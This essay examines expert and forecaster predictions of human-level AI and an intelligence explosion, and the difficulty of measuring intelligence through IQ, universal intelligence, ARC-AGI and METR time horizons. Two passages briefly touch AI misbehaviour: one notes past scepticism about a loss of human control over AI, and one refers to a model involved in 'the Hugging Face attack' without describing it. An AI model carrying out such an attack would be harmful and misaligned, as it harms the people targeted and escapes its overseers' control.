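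The predicted date by which machines could do every task moved 19 years closer in eight years, and nearly all of that shift came after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. If researchers keep moving their dates in the same direction, their earlier forecasts were probably too cautious. But some of the shift could come from asking different people, because AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023.

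The gap between the two columns is harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date predicted for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2024 it was 56 years later. AI Impacts has found a large gap every time, and Grace's group says it does not know why it is so large.

Part of the explanation is probably what respondents were thinking about just before they answered. Before the occupation question, they answer questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation that they think would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a judge or a priest may well give a later date than someone asked about "tasks", a word that suggests benchmarks. The survey tells respondents to consider whether automation is feasible and ignore whether anyone would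 adopt it, but that is hard to do for a job like priest. Respondents asked for the probability by a fixed year also tend to give answers that imply later dates than those asked for the year in which a given probability is reached.

Whatever the cause, changing a few words changed the forecast about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did, so the researchers cannot have had a settled date in mind. News reports that give only 2042 leave out this effect of wording, which is the best evidence of how uncertain the researchers are.

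### Researchers on the intelligence explosion

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked respondents about a version of Good's argument, which holds that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. When asked how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct", 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". Half therefore gave it at least roughly even odds. The median answer in 2022 was "about even", so the result had barely changed in six years.

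The median respondent in 2022 was more confident about slower versions of the idea, giving a 60% chance that within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, machines would be vastly better than people at all professions, and an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically in that time. Müller and Bostrom similarly found estimates of 75% for superintelligence within 30 years but 10% within two. AI researchers as a group have thus been fairly willing to believe in superintelligence but much less willing to believe it will arrive quickly, a distinction that headlines about what "experts think of the singularity" usually miss.

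Other surveys have asked whether current methods are enough to reach human-level AI. In 2025, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Just over half thought human-level AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence did, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

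A breakthrough could still be near. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the same poll, adds that 22.3% of the researchers thought human-level AI already existed, and a further 24.3% expected it within two years. On recursive self-improvement with little human involvement, 26.2% said that AI could already do it, and 2.9% said it never would. The sample is small, so a few people could shift any of these figures by several points. But when one researcher in five thinks human-level AI already exists and most of the others disagree, the profession is divided over what the term means as well as when it will happen.

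### Forecasting panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events in other fields. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that human-level AI existed. If this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute set a demanding standard for human-level AI, since the system has to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

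In July 2026, the community estimate on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Each question has its own definition, and the one for general AI requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, which the institute's definition does not. The two groups must therefore also disagree about how fast AI is improving, because a stricter definition alone does not explain the 18 years between 2032 and 2050.

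Recent results suggest that the institute's panels have been too cautious. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute says that its median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

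Its panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and if Alpöge's account of Claude's part in the proof is right, AI solved it about 14 years before the deadline. One event does not refute a forecast of 30%, but the experts who gave 30% or less need to explain why it came so early.

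The AI Impacts respondents have made similar mistakes. In 2016 they expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They also expected AI to drive a truck by 2027, but as LeCun often points out, no vehicle yet drives itself everywhere a person can. Researchers have tended to underestimate progress on tasks involving words and symbols and to overestimate progress on self-driving vehicles.

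### The moving date of AI Futures

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and sets off an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group has since revised its dates several times.

The group's first big revision moved its predictions later. In December 2025, its new model gave central dates of May 2031 for an AI that can do a company's programming by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. He added that the group's estimates were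 already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, because 2027 was only the single most likely year.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

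Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

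Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledged that the evidence had badly surprised them. Using METR's figures, they calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance by November. They then ran several new calculations, with results ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the calculations rely on figures from the same company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up from all causes were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end of that range, much of the reason for the new date disappears.

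In about eighteen months, the group moved its forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s and back. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and few of the group's critics publish enough numbers for anyone to check their accuracy. But a date that can move by several years after one report was never precise enough to justify naming a month and a year. In a follow-up to the 2012 study, Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reported that models generally beat expert judgement. The group's model was more explicit than an expert's hunch, but it does not seem to have been more accurate about the pace of progress in November.

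The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and suspects that many people are only now making changes they should have made months ago. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. So even people who follow AI closely and broadly agree about it differ over whether 2027 is likely.

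### Experts who changed their minds

Hofstadter, whose 1979 prediction about chess was wrong, spent most of the following decades doubting that machines would soon rival human thought. In a 2023 interview, he said he had imagined it might take hundreds of years, and described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic. He now thought AI might soon surpass people.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, changed his mind in the same year. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. In May 2023 he left Google, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He had reason to be cautious. In 2016 he had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they did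 within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists ten years later.

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, is a less clear case. In 2008, as president of the AAAI, he set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 2009 report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. In September 2026, Horvitz signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. But the scepticism of 2009 was the view of a group, and the signatories of 2026 claimed only that an explosion could happen. Somebody who thought one unlikely but worth preparing for could have signed both. Horvitz's signature shows that he takes the possibility seriously, but not that he predicts an explosion.

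An expert's change of mind is often better evidence than a steady conviction. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 for so long that we learn nothing about the state of AI in 2026 from his repeating it. Hofstadter had to give up views he had publicly defended for decades, with no obvious benefit to himself. But he and Hinton were reacting to the same few chatbots as everyone else, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence.

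### Reasons for distrust

The most obvious incentive to exaggerate is money. AI companies raise capital by promising what their systems will soon do, and their leaders predict earlier dates than other experts. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. We would see this gap if the executives were exaggerating, but also if they were better informed, since they know about unreleased models and the panel mostly does not.

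People with no commercial stake in AI help to separate the two explanations. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected to lose his equity as a result. His predicted dates are among the earliest, and commercial interest cannot explain them. Like most people who work on AI safety, he has an interest in being taken seriously, and a research group that warns of an intelligence explosion would struggle to raise money if nobody expected one. Academics who have built their reputations on doubting an intelligence explosion have the opposite interest.

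A company can reduce distrust by making predictions that could embarrass it, as Anthropic did when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for this but criticises the prediction for being imprecise and lacking intermediate steps that outsiders could check. The piece tries to define the prediction clearly enough to be proved true or false, and considers it unlikely to come true.

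Selection affects surveys too. In a set of interviews that AI Impacts included in its comparison, the median date was 2031 among researchers on human-level AI and 2062 among other AI researchers. People presumably choose to work on human-level AI because they already think it is achievable in their careers, so their belief came before their expertise. AI Impacts avoids this in its own surveys by inviting everyone who publishes at certain venues. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace's group found that most kinds of researcher replied at similar rates. But it could not check whether people who find the subject interesting were more likely to reply, and only about one in ten of those invited replied in 2024.

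The same surveys are probably skewed the other way in one respect. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the 2024 survey likely includes too few of their researchers, as its organisers admit. Those researchers see the newest systems first and have the most money at stake, so including too few of them reduces a bias but also leaves out some of the best information.

The last difficulty is that training a neural network and forecasting are different skills, and the record of 2022 suggests that neither is enough. The AI experts' forecasts for the mathematics olympiad were better than the superforecasters', but they still thought a gold medal very unlikely. Expertise in AI is most useful for short-term forecasts about specific tasks, where researchers soon find out how wrong they were. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is an example.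 After underestimating progress, its author raised his forecast for large programming jobs that a computer can check, and he will know within weeks whether he was right. He predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the jobs that take a person years, but would reach a 90% success rate only on jobs that take hours or days.

Nobody can get that kind of practice with an intelligence explosion. Predicting one also requires knowing how adding researchers affects scientific research, a question for economists as much as for computer scientists. AI researchers who judge Good's argument "likely" or "unlikely" are therefore partly giving an opinion outside their own field.

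## Why there is no agreed measure of intelligence

Researchers who know the same AI systems disagree about whether human-level AI already exists, and there is no accepted test that could settle the question. The lack of a measure is an even bigger problem for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence would rise faster and faster. To check such a prediction, researchers would need a scale for comparing one year's gain with the next year's.

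### Seventy-one definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some contradict one another. The psychologist Arthur Jensen called intelligence a general factor that runs through all kinds of performance, while another psychologist, Anne Anastasi, called it a combination of several functions. V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person already has, which would make most adults more intelligent than most children. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which means a child who learns quickly could be more intelligent than an expert.

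Edwin Boring, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. According to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, he admitted that the definition was narrow but thought that a rigorous discussion had to start there. His definition works for comparing people who take the same test, but it doesn't help decide which test a machine should take.

Legg and Hutter were more optimistic. They thought many of the definitions expressed the same idea in different words, and they combined the common features into their own definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is a fair summary of the AI researchers' definitions, most of which mention goals, success or adapting to new conditions. But a definition built from common features leaves out whatever people disagree about. Theirs leaves open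 whether intelligence is one ability or several, and whether a system that needs a million examples to learn something is as intelligent as one that needs ten.

Researchers continue to propose new definitions. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats every form of intelligence as a method for generating new things from given ones, and presents Legg and Hutter's definition as one aspect of this.

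Companies need to define human-level AI in their contracts, and OpenAI has used economic definitions. Its charter describes human-level AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted human-level AI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure profit, but Notes from the Circus objects that economic value changes with demand even if the system stays the same. For example, a rival could keep OpenAI below the threshold by giving away an equally good system, without making either system less intelligent.

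### What the general factor explains

Jensen's view goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance in all of them. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every large collection of mental tests, and *g* typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. It also predicts how well people do at school and, less reliably, at work.

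In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that *g* would appear even if the mind had no general ability, only many small, independent ones. If every test draws on a large sample of these abilities, any two tests will share some of them, so their scores will rise and fall together. The correlations between test scores therefore fit both Jensen's definition of intelligence and Anastasi's.

IQ, the usual estimate of *g*, is also unsuitable for describing an intelligence explosion, because it measures a person's position relative to other people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. An IQ of 200 would occur in about one person in 76 billion, which is more people than are alive, and an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning.

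IQ tests are also hard to apply to machines because they assume that the test-taker can do more than answer IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about people, for whom psychologists have checked that high scores are good evidence of wider ability. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a small program that got close to average human scores on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models now score above the human average, but that this alone does not show that human-level AI has arrived.

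Machines may also have a general factor. David Ilić reported in 2023 that one factor accounted for 85% of the differences between language models' benchmark scores, so it is reasonable to say that one language model is more capable overall than another. But developers build these models in similar ways, and a model with more training tends to be better at most things, so the factor may mainly reflect the amount of training. It also ranks models only against other models, as *g* ranks people only against other people.

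### Universal intelligence

Alan Turing proposed his conversation test in 1950 to avoid defining intelligence. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) objects that the test measures how closely a machine resembles people, since to pass it would have to fake typing errors and hide its talent for arithmetic. Judges can also mistake a person for a machine, as one did because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Since a machine can only pass or fail, the test could not show how far a superintelligence exceeded the human level.

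Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to anything from a fly to a superintelligence. They turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and keeps both coins if the guess is right.
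- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
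- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Agents that prefer simple explanations score higher under these weights. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. The four numbers don't rule out 58, yet people generally consider 10 the intelligent answer. An agent that reasons this way will do well on average in environments where simple rules are more likely than complicated ones.

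A system also needs breadth to score well on this measure. The chess program Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K requires proving that no shorter program gives the same description, but some shorter programs may run for a very long time without finishing. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, so there is no general way to rule out all the shorter ones. The formula also requires the agent's results in infinitely many environments.

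Researchers can approximate the 2007 formula for universal intelligence. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test, the C-Test, on a related measure of complexity that takes running time into account and can be calculated by a computer. One of its easier questions asks for the next letter in a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and a harder one asks what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x (g). But the test-taker only observes patterns and never has to act. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the 2007 formula as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. It replaces the formula's infinite sum with a sample of randomly generated programs. This method ranked a handful of simple learning programs sensibly, but it is far from a test that could compare Claude with a chemist.

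*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two deeper objections. One is that very simple environments dominate the result. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another gets about a millionth of the weight, and a chemistry laboratory takes far more bits to describe than a coin game. The abilities that make people hope for or fear superintelligence would therefore hardly affect the score.

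The other objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the choice of a *reference machine*. *Universal Intelligence* plays this down, because changing the machine alters that length, K, by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But even 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that any agent a computer can run would score close to the maximum if the reference machine were chosen to suit it. The formula therefore still depends on a judgement about which environments matter, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

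### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system as much skill as they like through enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two students get the same mark in an exam, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, most people would call the first more intelligent. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, he divided the difficulty of generalising to new situations by the sum of the system's *priors* (what it knew at the start) and its experience, and averaged the result over a range of tasks.

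*Universal Intelligence* rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting brain tissue or computing power, but Chollet's formula counts neither. A rat that learned algebra from a single lesson would seem remarkably intelligent whatever the size of its brain. The two measures also overlap, since an agent that learns quickly collects more reward and so gets a higher universal intelligence score.

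Chollet's formula can't be calculated exactly either, because it also measures information by the length of the shortest program. It is also hard to decide what counts as experience. A language model has read trillions of words before anyone gives it a new task. If that reading counts as experience, the model is a very slow learner. But the reading may be more like what evolution built into the human brain, in which case it belongs with the priors, and someone has to estimate how much evolution gave people. LeCun and his critics were arguing about the same question when they discussed the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours.

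Learning efficiency also matters less to someone worried about what machines will do. A system that needed a million times more practice than a person to become a brilliant AI researcher would still be one, and its developer could copy it.

To test his idea, Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and counting, so that a system cannot rely on stored knowledge. AI systems did poorly on them for about five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the cost limit set by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro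 at $0.52 a puzzle. The falling cost suggests progress in efficiency, though the figure excludes what Google spent on training.

### A score based on human abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a more practical approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined human-level AI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They derived ten areas of ability from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a hierarchy of human abilities under *g* that psychologists developed from decades of test results. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and each is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

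The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, although it was strong in mathematics and general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system could score 90% overall and still behave like someone with amnesia.

The equal weights, which count speed as much as reasoning, are a convention rather than a psychological finding, and different weights would give a different total. *Universal Intelligence* had criticised an earlier proposal to use human tests because such tests are centred on people, and the criticism applies here as well. A machine might be very capable in a way that no human test measures. For the singularity debate, the most serious limitation is that the score stops at 100%. It could help to show when machines reach the human level, but a system slightly above that level and one vastly above it would get the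 same score.

### Whether there is a single scale

These difficulties would be easier to accept if intelligence were a quantity, as temperature was even before there were good thermometers, but some critics deny that it is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum between two views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that can in principle be measured in any system, while pluralists think it is a collection of abilities that depend on context and cannot be reduced to one number.

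Kevin Kelly, a pluralist about intelligence, challenges anyone to rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at much else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reached a similar conclusion after Altman declared that the singularity had begun. In the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they write that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do.

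Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single score for intelligence requires arbitrary decisions about how to divide thinking into types of task and how much each type counts. Suppose a person scores 100 for both mathematics and practical tasks, while a machine scores 150 for mathematics and 50 for practical tasks. The person's overall score is 100 whatever the weights, but the machine's is 100 if the two types count equally, 110 if mathematics counts for 60%, and 90 if it counts for 40%. Which of them ranks higher therefore depends on the weights, and no experiment could show which weights are correct.

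Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that AI is likely to be a *strange intelligence*, combining superhuman insight with silly mistakes. If so, a silly mistake is weak evidence against a machine's general ability. The language models that recommended walking to the car wash could still be excellent at mathematics, though that would not show that they could run a small business.

However, some comparisons do not need a single scale. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this kind of comparison in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually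 pass the human level.

The first part of this answer is convincing, because later models improve on earlier ones at almost everything. The last part does not follow, because each model could beat its predecessor at every task and still be worse than people at some things. Alexander must also assume that improvement will continue in every area that matters until people have no important advantage left.

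Kelly thinks that a machine that does everything will lose to specialists, because engineering always involves trade-offs. He notes that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. But trade-offs within one program do not limit what a machine can do if it has access to other programs. A language model that plays chess badly can run a chess program, just as a person can drive a car instead of trying to run at 100 kilometres an hour.

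The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) objects to comparing machines with individuals. People achieve most of what they do through shared language, institutions and knowledge accumulated over generations, so an AI system that outperforms one person has not outperformed human intelligence. This sets a much higher standard, and it is a useful reply to anyone who treats an exam result as a sign of superintelligence. But language models learn from what people have collectively written, and copies of them can work together. If a developer ran thousands of copies as researchers, the fair comparison would be with a scientific field, and the copies might still outperform it.

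Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion avoids the objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, because it needs only some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability. Programmers can compare two programs by their results without defining intelligence.

Economic models of self-improvement avoid the problem in a similar way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that several recent models track how efficiently AI uses computing power but hold its intelligence fixed. He calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", because it produces ever more workers of the same quality. Such an explosion could still transform the world, but in Ord's view nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

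### The same progress on different scales

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to attach numbers to the ranks. Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed this problem, and he illustrates it with chess. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

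Suppose a chess program starts level with a human champion who never improves, and then gains 100 points a year. Each year multiplies its odds of winning by 10^(100/400), or about 1.8. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
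| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning rises quickly and then levels off. An optimist could publish the odds and a sceptic the chance of winning, and both would be describing the same games.

In his case against the singularity, Walsh pointed out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He assumed for the sake of argument that there is a single scale and that it is "appropriate and reasonable", but he did not say how to recognise such a scale.

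The choice of scale explains some of the confusion about whether AI progress is exponential. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that it was, Kurzweil replied that each new level of intelligence takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while intelligence rises only one level at a time. Altman has also written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but he added that the economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially. If he is right, returns in intelligence could diminish while the effects on the economy are explosive. Whether he is right depends on what counts as one step, and Notes from the Circus objects that nobody has shown that the steps are equal.

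Some predictions hold even when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so Ord can say whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date without choosing which of them to use as the measure. This does not work for scales with a maximum, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which is limited because the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1. However fast machines improved, their scores could only approach that limit, so the measure could never show unlimited exponential growth.

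### What a time horizon measures

METR's *time horizon* avoids some of these problems by using a familiar unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

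METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Two hours is twice as long as one, so METR can describe this length as doubling, whereas IQ scores can't be compared in that way. But a task that takes people twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard. Copying out a long document by hand takes longer than solving a short puzzle, but it isn't necessarily harder. The estimates also depend heavily on the required success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, METR estimated a task length of about an hour at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

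Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's *mean time between failures*, the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A system that gets 99% of its steps right makes a mistake every 100 steps on average, and one that gets 99.9% right makes a mistake every 1,000. A further gain of only 0.1 percentage points, to 100%, makes the interval infinite. An infinite time horizon would similarly mean perfect reliability, for any length of time, on the kinds of task in METR's collection. Another system could still be far more capable at harder problems.

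Ord explains this with a distinction from physics. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole gave infinite values at its edge. Physicists later realised that these infinities came from his choice of coordinates, and that nothing there was infinite. An infinite time horizon could be the same kind of *coordinate singularity*, with the graph shooting upwards as reliability reached 100%.

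The system might also lack abilities that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Another untested ability is to keep learning while at work, which Bostrom said today's AI lacks, according to The Week. For example, Riemer and Peter point out in the University of Sydney article that the model in the Hugging Face attack was identical before and after the attack, and had learned nothing from what it did.

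Ord's argument, however, is about routine tasks. Someone who spends a year on a real project usually has to learn things that nobody has written down, so a system that reliably completed such projects would need either to learn or to keep very good notes. Long time horizons on varied and unfamiliar work would be much better evidence of general intelligence than long time horizons on routine tasks.

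### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The most disputed result of 2026 comes from the third version of Chollet's test. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and ARC Prize compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need. This tests learning during the task, as Chollet's definition requires. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize released the test in March, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

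On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the other used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a game goes on.

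OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize uses 62.7% as Astra's figure for comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was human-level AI.

Each number is useful for a different purpose. Customers use a model together with its harness, so 99.9% is a better guide to what the complete system can do in these games. To find out whether Astra learns better than Claude, ARC Prize has to give both the same harness. Under Chollet's definition, if engineers build their own understanding of a kind of task into the harness, it counts among the system's priors and should lower the estimate of its intelligence. General software for managing memory would lower the estimate much less than software designed for these games.

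Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result in March. Machines may have become much better at exploring unfamiliar situations, or developers may have trained them on similar games once they knew what the test looked like. ARC Prize keeps the games used for its official scores private, so systems cannot memorise the answers, but developers can still train them on games of the same style.

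ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra human-level AI is consistent with how Chollet has used these tests. He wrote in 2024 that human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't require a scale of intelligence or a weighting of different abilities. But test designers may overlook such a task, and any they do find may reveal a gap as unimportant as a person's inability to remember several thousand acorns.

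## Whether machines can imagine and invent

Inventing something new is different from playing ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover rules that somebody else wrote. Many critics of the singularity doubt that machines can invent. If they are right, machines could speed up research by applying existing ideas, but progress would still depend on people for new ones.

### What imagination is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) defines imagining as representing something without aiming to represent things as they actually are. For example, someone can imagine a city on the Moon without believing that there is one. Philosophers have struggled to give a fuller definition. Kendall Walton, who wrote perhaps the most influential modern book on the subject, described many cases of imagining but admitted that he could not say what they had in common.

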